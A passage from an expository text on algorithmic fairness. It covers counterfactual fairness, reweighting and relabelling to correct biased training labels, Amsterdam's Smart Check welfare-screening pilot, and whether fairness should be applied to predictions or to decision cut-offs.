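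Silva's distinction between predictions and decisions partly answers this argument. The original criterion applies to predictions about one person at a time, and a college can weigh those predictions against other goals when it allocates places. The college therefore doesn't need an admissions lottery, but the same argument still applies to a prediction based only on race and score. If a person could have had any score in the other group, such a prediction meets the criterion only if it is the same for everyone.

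### What the principal has to supply

Silva describes counterfactual fairness as a constraint that filters the information a predictor may use. A coin flip satisfies this constraint, so it does not replace the loss in the model's objective, and the builder still has to search for the permitted predictor with the lowest loss. The constraint has no definite meaning until the principal chooses a causal graph and the paths along which the protected attribute may affect the prediction.

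Much depends on these choices in the promotion example. The firm with biased supervisors and the firm that trained only group A have the same records, with promotion rates of 60% for A and 40% for B. Suppose both use squared loss.

| Cause of the gap | Effect the principal permits | Prediction for A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Biased supervisors | None | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Biased supervisors | The supervisors' bias, for a forecast of promotions | 0.6 / 0.4 |
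| Unequal training | None | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Unequal training | Training and the skill it produces | 0.6 / 0.4 |

The last row suits a firm that needs to know who can do a senior job now, and the row above it suits a firm that wants to disregard the advantage it gave A.

No row gives 0.6 for both groups, the promotion rate a fair firm would have if bias had only held B back. The constraint can close the gap between the groups, whether it comes from the labels or from the loss function, but the average prediction still comes from the recorded promotions. A firm that wants 0.6 for everyone needs different labels, such as labels from a simulated world in which the attribute has no effects. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) compares this approach with counterfactual fairness.

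## Training on the labels of a fairer world

The biased firm can train its model on different labels, but first it has to decide what is wrong with its records. If it thinks a fair process would have promoted 60% of each group, it can change some of group B's labels to "promoted", or count B's promotions more heavily, until the training data match that belief. Ordinary training will then produce a prediction of 0.6 for everyone.

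### Two assumptions about the records

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes people in two ways. The construct space places them according to the constructs that matter for a decision, and distance in it measures how alike two people really are for the task. The observed space represents the same people by their measured attributes. The paper defines a procedure as fair if people who are close in the construct space get similar decisions.

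Since nobody can see the construct space, a builder has to assume something about it. One assumption is "what you see is what you get", meaning that measurement barely changes the distance between any two people. The other is "we're all equal", meaning that the groups have similar abilities in the construct space. Friedler and colleagues show that a builder needs the first assumption to guarantee fairness in their sense, and the second to guarantee that a procedure does not discriminate between groups. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses stricter versions, where the first requires the observed space to reflect the construct space accurately and the second requires the groups to be identical in the construct space.

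If the records show a gap between groups, at least one of the strict assumptions is false, and both may be. A firm could train only group A and also have supervisors who underrate group B. Group B would then be less prepared than group A, but by less than the records show.

The answer can also depend on when people are measured. Friedler and colleagues ask when in a person's life a college should measure qualities such as intelligence. At the firm that trained only A, the groups were equal when they were hired and unequal when they were considered for promotion. Someone who says "we're all equal" about this firm might mean at hiring or at promotion.

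This ambiguity obscures the difference between two reasons for changing a label. A supervisor may have underrated someone who can already do the job, in which case the new label corrects an error. Or the person may not be ready for the job because they lack training, in which case the old label was accurate and the new one describes the outcome in a more just world.

### Recovering labels that someone misrecorded

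Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study a simple kind of label error. Group A's labels are correct, but in group B each positive label flips to negative with probability v, regardless of the person's other features. The goal is to find the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the true labels. They assume that this classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate, η, throughout both groups.

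Ordinary training can fail badly on such data. Among the members of B whom the best classifier accepts, only a fraction (1 − η)(1 − v) have positive labels. If η is 10% and v is 50%, that fraction is 45%. Even among the strongest candidates in B, most then have negative labels, so the rule that makes the fewest errors on the recorded labels rejects everyone in B.

One statistic survives the damage. Suppose that B has 1,000 members, half of them truly positive, and that the best classifier accepts 500.

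| Members of B | Accepted by the best classifier | Rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Truly negative | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Positive in the records | 225 | 25 | 90% |
| Negative in the records | 275 | 475 | 37% |

The random changes remove half of the positives in each column, so the true positive rate is still 90% when the builder measures it on the recorded positives. This matches the rate in group A, so the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates. A rule that rejects all of B has a true positive rate of zero in that group, so it can satisfy equal opportunity only by also rejecting all of A, which causes many errors on labels that are correct.

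Blum and Stangl prove that training under this constraint recovers the best classifier if A's good labels outweigh B's bad ones. If B makes up a share r of the population and its labels have no other fault, the condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2v) − η] > 0.

The first term is the surplus of positive over negative labels among the members of A whom the best classifier accepts. The second is the same surplus in B, which becomes negative when false negatives are common. With groups of equal size and η at 10%, the condition holds until v reaches about 89%. Beyond that point, the constraint leads to rejecting everyone in both groups, because that rule has the fewest recorded errors of any that satisfy it. If B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, the method works for any v below 1, even if the data also omit some of B's members at random within each true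 label.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the best classifier accepted only 20% of B, with the same error rate, its true positive rate there would be 69%, and a constraint requiring 90% in both groups would exclude it. Blum and Stangl therefore assume a version of "we're all equal", which they suggest may be realistic for some alleged offences, where groups offend at similar rates but are arrested at different rates. The labelling errors must also be random. If supervisors overlooked only the 50 good candidates whom the best classifier would reject, its recorded true positive rate in B would be 100%, and the constraint would again exclude it.

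The choice of constraint matters too. Equalised odds is stricter because it also requires equal false positive rates. In the table, the best classifier has a recorded false positive rate of 37% in B, although its true rate is 10% in both groups. Equalised odds rules out this classifier because of the same label errors that the constraint is supposed to correct.

### Changing the weights and keeping the labels

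A builder can instead count each positive label in B more than once, so that positives make up the same share of B as of A. If a is the share of positives in A, Blum and Stangl's weight is

Z = [1 − a(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − a)].

Suppose that 60% of each group at the biased firm deserved promotion, and that supervisors passed over a third of the deserving members of B. Then a is 0.6, v is 1/3 and Z is 2.25. Promotions make up 40% of B's records, and multiplying by Z raises their total weight from 0.4 to 0.9, while the other records keep a total weight of 0.6. The model therefore learns a promotion rate of 60% for B, which counterfactual fairness could not supply from the recorded promotions.

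Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, reach a similar method from another assumption. They suppose that the true labels satisfy some fairness criterion, such as demographic parity, and that the people who assigned the recorded labels tried to be accurate but had a certain amount of bias. In mathematical terms, the recorded probabilities are as close to the true ones as that amount of bias allows, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It follows that, under demographic parity, the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. The builder does not know this factor and finds it by trial:

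1. Train a model with all cases weighted equally, and set a number λ to 0 for each protected group.
2. Compare the group's average prediction with the average for everyone.
3. Raise λ if the group's average is too low, or reduce it if the average is too high, in proportion to the gap.
4. Give the group's positive cases a weight of e^λ/(1 + e^λ) and its negative cases a weight of 1/(1 + e^λ).
5. Retrain the model and repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

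If the biased firm lists only B as protected, λ rises to about 0.81, B's positive cases get a weight of 0.69 and its negative cases 0.31, and the model predicts 0.6 for both groups. If the firm lists A as well, A's weights shift the other way and the model predicts 0.5 for both. The first figure is the promotion rate of a fair firm that could add senior posts, and the second is that of a fair firm that could not. A builder filling in the list of protected groups could choose between the two without noticing.

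Jiang and Nachum prefer weighting the training examples to changing their labels, partly because the law might treat altered labels as falsified data. They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". An ordinary model then classified 88.18% of the test images correctly, the reweighted model 96.16%, and a model trained on the true labels 97.85%. The test favoured the method, because the researchers could use the true share of 2s, 10%, as the target, whereas the biased firm has no such figure.

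The two papers' assumptions can also give different answers from the same data. For people in B whose records show a 60% chance of promotion, a weight of 2.25 raises the model's prediction to 77%. That is right if the bias multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor, but if supervisors instead passed over a random third of deserving people, the true figure is 90%. The reweighted model still correctly places these people above 50%, which is all that Blum and Stangl promise, but the firm should not read its output as a probability.

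Reweighting can fail altogether when the data have more than one fault. In an example from Blum and Stangl, a quarter of each group is truly positive. Group B has 240 members, 60 of them positive, but two thirds of its negative cases never enter the data and half of its positive cases are mislabeled as negative. The data then contain 120 members of group B, 30 of them labeled positive. That is still a quarter, so there is no gap between the groups to correct and reweighting changes nothing. The equal opportunity constraint can still recover the best classifier here.

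### A fictitious world without the attribute's effects

If the firm never trained group B, its records may be correct, with no errors to fix. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* addresses the second reason for changing labels. It describes training on data from a "fictitious and normatively desired" world, where a protected attribute has no direct or indirect effect on the outcome. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl proposed the idea of such a world.

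In the paper's main example, a bank predicts whether borrowers will fail to repay. In the causal graph, group membership and age each have arrows to loan size, existing debt and repayment. Loan size and debt also affect repayment. In the fictitious world, the arrows from group membership disappear and the others stay. Age keeps its actual value because group membership does not affect it, but loan size, debt and repayment all have to change.

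The researchers estimate the new values by rank. If a woman's loan is larger than 30% of the loans taken out by women her age, they replace it with the amount that is larger than 30% of the loans taken out by men that age. They do the same for debt and then for the label. One of their two methods, fairadapt, estimates the whole distribution of each variable. The other, residual-based warping, uses the difference between a person's actual value and the value a fitted model predicts. Both methods assume that people would keep their rank in the other group, an assumption that also caused difficulties for counterfactual fairness.

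Rival fairness criteria agree in this world because features and labels no longer depend on group. A model's predictions therefore don't depend on group either, and predictions and labels have the same joint distribution in every group. Any statistic computed from the two, such as a false positive rate, is then equal across groups. The theorems showing that these criteria conflict don't apply here, because they require groups to differ in how often the outcome occurs (and prediction to be imperfect).

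The researchers simulated 25 datasets of 10,000 borrowers, for which they could also generate the true fictitious world. They then used 83,808 mortgage applications made in Wisconsin in 2022 by Black and non-Hispanic White applicants, with loan approval as the label. The table gives the gaps between groups in percentage points. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct.

| Data for training and testing | Positive predictions | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision | AUC |
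|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, real world | 17.5 | 21.8 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.887 |
| Simulation, fictitious world | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.897 |
| Simulation, fairadapt | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.886 |
| Simulation, warping | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.893 |
| Mortgages, as recorded | 19.1 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 10.9 | 0.716 |
| Mortgages, fairadapt | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.712 |
| Mortgages, warping | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.713 |

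Lenders had approved 67.9% of the White applicants and 48.6% of the Black applicants. Warping raised the approval rate for Black applicants to 67.9%, adding about 840 approvals among some 4,360 people.

The paper notes that a builder could also move the data in the opposite direction, since either way removes the effect of the attribute. But the result would be very different for a lender, because giving White applicants the outcomes of Black applicants at the same rank would make the approval rate 48.6% for everyone. A world without the effects of race could have either rate, so the principal has to specify which one it means.

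The mortgage experiment also mixes the two reasons for changing labels. Some refusals may have been discrimination against people who could have repaid. Others may reflect debts that would have made repayment difficult, whatever caused the debts. The transformation treats both alike, and the two cannot be distinguished in the data, which record approvals rather than repayments. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs a correct causal graph and that they treated every effect of race as unjust. They also treated gender as a background factor, which left out possible effects of sex discrimination.

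### Whether the trade-off with accuracy disappears

Fairness constraints usually make a model less accurate on recorded labels. In one of Jiang and Nachum's tests, imposing demographic parity on a model that predicted whether a community had a high crime rate raised its error from 11.6% to 30.1%. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* concludes that practitioners no longer have to choose between fairness and predictive performance. It tested models trained on real-world data with an increasing penalty on the gap between groups. As the gap closed, AUC fell on real-world test data but rose on the transformed test data.

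The example of the biased firm shows that it takes little to produce this reversal. The table gives the squared loss of three models on the recorded promotions and on two sets of invented labels.

| Prediction for A / B | Recorded labels (60% / 40%) | Equal labels (50% / 50%) | Reversed labels (40% / 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

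The model that best matches the labels scores highest on them. If the labels assume that the groups are equal, a model that predicts equal outcomes will score well, just as a model that favoured group B would score well on labels that favoured B. High accuracy on transformed data therefore shows that a model fits its builder's idea of a just world, but gives no reason to accept that idea.

The paper treats a transformation as successful if enforcing demographic parity improves performance on the transformed data. In the simulations, the researchers could also compare the result with the true fictitious world, which makes the check more convincing, but no such world exists for the mortgages. A much cruder method, such as approving randomly chosen Black applicants until the approval rates matched, would probably pass the first check too.

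When labels are misrecorded, by contrast, the trade-off can disappear. If a supervisor wrongly marked a member of B as unready, that person can do the job, and the firm can find this out by promoting people and watching how they perform. The constraint that Blum and Stangl recommend makes a model more accurate about the actual world, as choosing a better label did for the health-cost algorithm. No one can check labels from a fictitious world this way, because borrowers will repay or default in the actual one. A lender that trains on those labels still predicts repayment less accurately, although the new test labels no longer measure the loss.

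### When moving closer to an ideal makes things worse

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) connects such methods to an older dispute in political philosophy between ideal theory, which describes how a perfectly just world would operate, and non-ideal theory, which starts from actual injustices and looks for remedies. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that much research on fair machine learning is a simple form of ideal theory, because researchers pick an equality that a just world would show, measure how far the real world departs from it, and adjust a model to close the gap. This approach can lead to misguided policies because it ignores how the gap arose, who is responsible for dealing with it, and what effects the adjustment will have.

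Closeness to an ideal is a poor guide to which option is better. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of someone who likes red wine best but may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red.

The firm that trained only group A could end up with such a mixture. In a just version of the firm, both groups would get the training and win promotion equally often. If the actual firm fits its model to that world's labels and promotes the people with the highest scores, it copies the equal promotions but still trains only group A. Some members of B will then take senior jobs without the preparation their colleagues had. If they struggle, supervisors who doubted the group may conclude that their doubts were right.

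John Rawls, the best-known defender of ideal theory, held in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that it is the only basis for systematically understanding the more pressing problems of injustice. Sen replies that people can often tell which of two policies is more just without describing a perfect society. The firm's managers, for instance, can see that offering B the training would be an improvement, whatever promotion rate they think ideal.

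A defender of idealised labels can also argue that the builder has to train on something, and that training on recorded labels makes the firm's past conduct the target. Causal methods answer part of the objection too, because their graphs represent how a gap arose, and Bothmann and colleagues have a version that keeps the effects a principal considers acceptable. But the graphs don't show what will happen when someone acts on the new forecasts.

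The objection is weaker if the firm uses the idealised forecast to plan training. For each member of B, the difference between the forecast for a fair firm and the forecast for the actual one estimates how much the missing training lowers that person's performance. If the causal model is right, the firm could use this difference to decide whom to train first, and keep using ordinary forecasts of performance to fill posts that need someone now.

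### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a reweighted model on real people in 2023. When residents apply for welfare, caseworkers send suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit homes. The city wanted an algorithm called Smart Check to take over this first screening, so that there would be fewer investigations and a larger share of them would find a problem.

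Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together after the city released the model and its code. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes the resulting article, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals for each group. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, but the overall results were similar.

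The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, with "investigation-worthy" as the label. It admitted that investigators had some leeway in applying this label. The model used 15 features, including assets and earlier benefits but not gender, nationality or age. The city tested fairness by comparing the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

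Other measures gave a different picture of the original model, as figures from Lighthouse Reports show:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with no problem who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had no problem | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. The figures also imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were labeled "investigation-worthy", compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. The difference could reflect biased investigators, the way caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, or real differences in the applications. The published accounts describe no independent measure that could have distinguished between these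 explanations.

The city corrected the model by changing how much weight cases had in training. Among investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. Before the pilot, the city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and investigators re-examined the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The table shows which group each method was more likely to flag wrongly.

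| Screening method | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch applicants | Women |
| Original model, before the pilot | Non-Dutch applicants, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

The correction had seemed to work, and internal tests had suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But in the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports also found that parents were more likely to be wrongly flagged, and that the reweighting had widened this gap.

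The pilot failed partly because a cut-off that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have raised the cut-off, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may account for some of the reversal in a pilot of this size. The training data may also have had two faults, one from caseworkers' influence on which cases were included and the other from investigators' labels. Blum and Stangl show that reweighting can fail when both faults are present.

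The accounts disagree about when the pilot ran and how it worked. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August and says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city with no direct comparison. The Pulitzer Center version says that a person reviewed each application at the same time. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, dates the pilot from April to July and says that an employee checked each flagged application before any full investigation.

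That entry also includes the city's pre-pilot evaluation, which found that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city last updated the entry in September 2025. It marks the system as out of use but still lists the earlier findings as advantages, and it gives no results from the pilot.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, but wanted about 12 more months to improve it. The city estimates it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

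In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and advocates had asked Amsterdam to stop the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment affected people's basic rights. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, although in its own test they had wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

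## Whether to correct the prediction or the decision

Amsterdam tried to make its welfare screening fairer by changing the model. It could instead have trained the most accurate model possible and then chosen, for each group, the score above which a case would go to an investigator. Some social scientists and economists generally recommend that the model estimate the outcome as accurately as possible, and that the principal apply its idea of justice in the rule that turns estimates into decisions.

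### The case for leaving predictions alone

*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2022) uses "fairness" for predictions and "justice" for the rules by which an institution distributes something scarce. Under its definition, a prediction algorithm is fair if its errors are unrelated to any characteristic of the people it scores, including ones no law protects, such as left-handedness. This is an ideal, since nobody can check whether the errors are related to characteristics missing from the data.

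An allocation rule is just, in their sense, if it follows a principle that the institution can defend to the people affected. They discuss equality, desert, need and efficiency, and the same forecast can be used to apply several of these principles. For example, a university department might predict how many citations each researcher's work will get. It could then interview the 10% of applicants with the highest forecasts, because they deserve it, or offer career support to the 10% of its staff with the lowest, because they need it.

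A forecast can be fair in this sense and still reflect past discrimination, because it has to track real differences between groups, whatever caused them. Kuppler and colleagues agree that such differences may call for correction, but say corrections "should be applied at the decision step and not the prediction step". Training on idealised labels corrects the prediction instead, and people who use the model later may not know what its builder changed.

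Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, use economics to reach the same conclusion. They argue that a preference for equity can change how people use a prediction function, for instance by setting different cut-offs for different groups, but "the function itself should not change". Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, prove a version of this for a social planner who makes the decisions and cares about both efficiency and equality between groups. The best training procedure is the same however much weight the planner gives to equality, and it uses every predictive feature, including group membership. This is because training only summarises the data, and a planner who can set the cut-offs afterwards gains nothing from discarding information.

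### One model, three lenders

Suppose a model predicts whether applicants would repay a loan, and its scores are calibrated within each group. Of 100 applicants from group A, 40 have a 95% chance of repaying, 40 have an 80% chance and 20 have a 60% chance. Of 100 applicants from group B, the numbers are 20, 40 and 40. If a repaid loan is worth V to the lender and a default costs C, it is worth lending to someone with repayment probability p when pV is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

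p > C/(V + C).

| Lender | Value of a repaid loan | Cost of a default | Cut-off | Loans to A / B | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial bank | 10 | 90 | 90% | 40 / 20 | 3 |
| Public lender | 30 | 90 | 75% | 80 / 60 | 19 |
| Public lender that favours B | 30 for A, 90 for B | 90 | 75% for A, 50% for B | 80 / 100 | 35 |

All three lenders use the same model. The public lender can start favouring B without retraining the model, and its critics can see exactly what it changed and that the change results in 16 more defaults.

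The public lender could make the same loans by having the builder raise B's lowest scores from 60% to 80%. It would then expect 27 defaults but get 35. If the commercial bank used the altered model, the new scores would still fall below its cut-off, so B would gain nothing there. Altering scores helps only at some cut-offs, and it misleads everyone who reads the scores as probabilities.

*Designing equitable algorithms* argues that popular fairness constraints on models often worsen outcomes for marginalised groups, as the college's admissions lottery did, and can leave every group worse off.

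### How a loss function can make the decision

A builder can accidentally merge prediction and decision through the choice of loss function. In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) imagine a model that uses applicants' degrees to predict whether they will pass a hiring test. Among men, 80% have degrees in maths and 20% in statistics, and among women the shares are reversed. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, so 50.6% of men and 49.4% of women pass, a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

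With squared loss, the best model predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and the gap between men's and women's average predictions is also 0.012. With zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the best model instead predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It therefore predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 0.6.

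Zero-one loss has the same effect as a cut-off of 50%. By the lenders' formula, that cut-off suits an employer only if the value of hiring someone who passes equals the cost of hiring someone who fails. The builder makes this assumption by using zero-one loss, though the employer may never have considered it.

*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) divides a disparity into the part that comes from the recorded outcome and the part that the cut-off adds. If a company used to hire 51% of men and 49% of women, and a model predicts those rates, a cut-off of 50% selects every man and no woman. Of the resulting gap of 100 percentage points, 2 come from past hiring and 98 from the cut-off. For the biased firm, whose model predicts 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, 20 points would come from past hiring and 80 from the cut-off. A cut-off can also narrow a gap. If the scores were 0.9 and 0.6, both groups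 would be above the cut-off and everyone would be selected.

### When the best predictor widens a gap

Ashurst and colleagues use structural causal models to work out when the best available predictor could show a larger gap between groups than the labels do. If any loss function is allowed, this can happen in a causal graph exactly when some feature helps to predict the label, given the other features, and is also associated with the protected attribute. Most data about people will contain such a feature. But meeting this condition means only that the gap can widen under some equations that fit the graph. In 20% of 1,000 randomly generated models that met the condition, the best predictor under zero-one loss widened the gap by more than 0.01.

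The condition is stricter for losses such as squared loss and log loss, where the best prediction is the average label among cases with the same features. For these losses, the gap can widen only if the model also lacks the protected attribute and that attribute would add information about the label. Of 1,000 random models that met these conditions, 16% widened the gap by more than 0.01. The degree example does not meet them, because sex adds no information about the label once the model has the applicant's degree.

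Another of their examples does. Half of the men and half of the women on a music course have high aptitude. At the end of the course, 95% of students with high aptitude pass the final test, as do 5% of the others, so men and women pass equally often. The model sees only the result of an initial test, which every man with high aptitude passes but only 90% of such women do. Among students with low aptitude, 5% of each sex pass it. The best predictions under squared loss are:

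| Initial result | Without sex as a feature | With sex: men | With sex: women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.136 |
| Passed | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.903 |

The initial test fails some able women, but any man who fails it must have low aptitude. A model that cannot tell these women and men apart gives them the same score, so men's predictions average 0.04 higher than women's even though the labels show no gap. (The paper gives 0.01 for men who failed, but its pass rates imply 0.05.)

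Supplying the protected attribute always removes the incentive to widen the gap under such losses. If X stands for the other features, the best prediction is E(Y | X, A), and its average within group a is

E[E(Y | X, A) | A = a] = E(Y | A = a),

which is the group's average label.

The result is about group averages, so individuals can still lose. For example, women who passed the initial test get 0.903 with sex as a feature and 0.905 without it. The result also applies only to optimal predictors, and a model trained on too little data may be far from optimal. If the employer uses a cut-off to turn the predictions into yes-or-no decisions, the gap can widen again. Ashurst and colleagues note that accepting each person with a probability equal to their score would avoid this, though few employers would want to hire that way.

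The most serious limit is that a model can reproduce a biased label's gap without widening it. Suppose reviewers score maths and statistics graduates equally, at 5, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. With the same 80/20 split, a model that sees only degrees gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, but statisticians now score lower because most of them are women. If the builder adds sex as a feature, the two degrees are scored equally again, but the full 2-point bias against women returns. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) makes a similar point about COMPAS. At almost every cut-off, the score added little to the disparity in its training data, yet its false positive rates differed between racial groups.

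### Whether a prediction can be unjust in itself

Even a builder who leaves all decisions to others has to choose whose errors to work hardest on. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, therefore argue that models can be just or unjust in themselves, apart from the decisions people make with them. They hold that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately worsening it for advantaged ones. They point out that sensors, censuses and medical research tend to work better for people who are already better off, which helps keep others disadvantaged. Poor performance is a greater wrong if it was avoidable, if it comes from training on an unjust past, or if a powerful organisation endorses the model.

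Suppose a model will score 900 people from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged one. One version is right for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, making 120 errors. Another is right for 88% and 80%, making 128. Ordinary training picks the version with fewer errors. The principle probably favours the other one, but that depends on whether 18 more errors in the advantaged group are disproportionate to 10 fewer in the disadvantaged group, and the principle does not define "disproportionate".

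This view modifies the separation between prediction and decision but does not abandon it. Lazar and Stone warn that engineers who adjust predictions to fit their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. They also argue that judging a model by the decisions it will lead to is circular, because people cite the model to justify those decisions. They propose testing models across a range of reasonable cut-offs and letting people with proper authority choose the cut-off.

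The principle helps little in the case of the biased firm. Measured against recorded promotions, the firm's model has a squared loss of 0.24 for both groups, and nobody could lower that loss for group B.

### Lowering risk scores on purpose

Zhang argues in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2022) that the fairest version of the algorithms US courts use to decide whom to detain before trial would lower the risk scores of Black defendants. Zhang starts from relational equality, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that people are equal when they can take part in society as equals. Taking part as equals requires basic capabilities, such as physical safety, the chance to work and standing as a citizen.

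Detention damages all of these. In neighbourhoods where many people are already in jail, it also damages families, churches and the social networks through which people find work. Incarceration rates are especially high in majority-Black neighbourhoods, so errors made at equal rates for Black and White defendants would still cause unequal harm.

Zhang would lower the scores even if arrest data were unbiased, and accepts that this would make them less accurate. Correcting for biased policing is different because it could make the scores more accurate.

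Detention's harm results from the decision, so a court can also account for it by changing the cut-off. Suppose a court detains people when their chance of offending is above 30%, because it considers detention 30% as bad as the crime it might prevent. If detention does a third more harm in some communities, the cut-off there should be 40%. Subtracting 10 percentage points from those defendants' scores and keeping the cut-off at 30% would detain the same people. Zhang treats the two methods as interchangeable, on the simplifying assumption that the algorithm's decision is final.

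In practice a judge makes the decision, so correcting the prediction and correcting the decision have different effects. If a builder lowers the score to 25% for someone whose risk is 35%, the judge gets a false estimate and may also use it to decide how closely to supervise the person after release. Rambachan and colleagues cite work by Cowgill and Stevenson showing that people who know a prediction has been manipulated may do best to ignore it. But a builder who cannot influence the judge's cut-off may have no way to reduce the harm except by changing the score.

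One objection is that releasing more people will lead to more crime before trial. Zhang replies that even a few days in jail are associated with more offending later, and that only 1% of defendants released before trial in Washington, D.C., went on to commit violent offences. Zhang thinks each jurisdiction should decide democratically how much risk to accept. That seems to favour changing the cut-off, because voters can see and debate it more easily than an adjustment inside a score.

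### Whether to predict individual outcomes at all

Both of these proposals assume that the institution will go on scoring people. Wang and colleagues question this assumption. They define predictive optimization as the use of machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis. From 387 reports, articles and web pages they collected 47 possible examples, then picked eight that were in use, well documented and especially consequential. They examined each for seven flaws:

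- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- The label may not measure the construct.
- The people the model scores may differ from those in its training data.
- People's lives may be too unpredictable for the model to be accurate.
- Performance may differ between groups in ways that no change to the algorithm can fix.
- People may have no effective way to challenge a decision.
- People may change their behaviour to get a better score.

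Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of each flaw in all eight systems. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to justify them before deployment, rather than critics having to prove harm afterwards. For more than half of the 56 pairings of flaw and system, the evidence comes from similar systems or from the researchers' own analysis, partly because developers disclose so little. The eight systems were not a random sample, so the study does not show how common the flaws are elsewhere.

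Wang and colleagues dispute the idea that some policy problems need only a forecast. Kleinberg and co-authors compared such problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. Their main example was hip and knee replacement, where a model could identify patients likely to die too soon to benefit. By their estimate, giving the riskiest 10% of patients' operations to others would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object that the model wrongly delays almost four patients for each futile operation it prevents, and that a forecast of death does not measure how much each survivor would gain from a new joint.

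Wang and colleagues suggest replacing such systems with lotteries among people who meet a minimum standard, or with simple categories. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce in the United States, officials gave priority by age, which predicts the risk of death, but also to healthcare workers, partly to recognize the dangers they had faced. People could understand these rules and argue about them. Both alternatives fit the scheme of Kuppler and colleagues, who treat a lottery as a form of equality. But Wang and colleagues do not measure whether lotteries or categories would work better than the eight systems, and simple rules can share some of the same flaws, such as relying on poor stand-ins for what matters.

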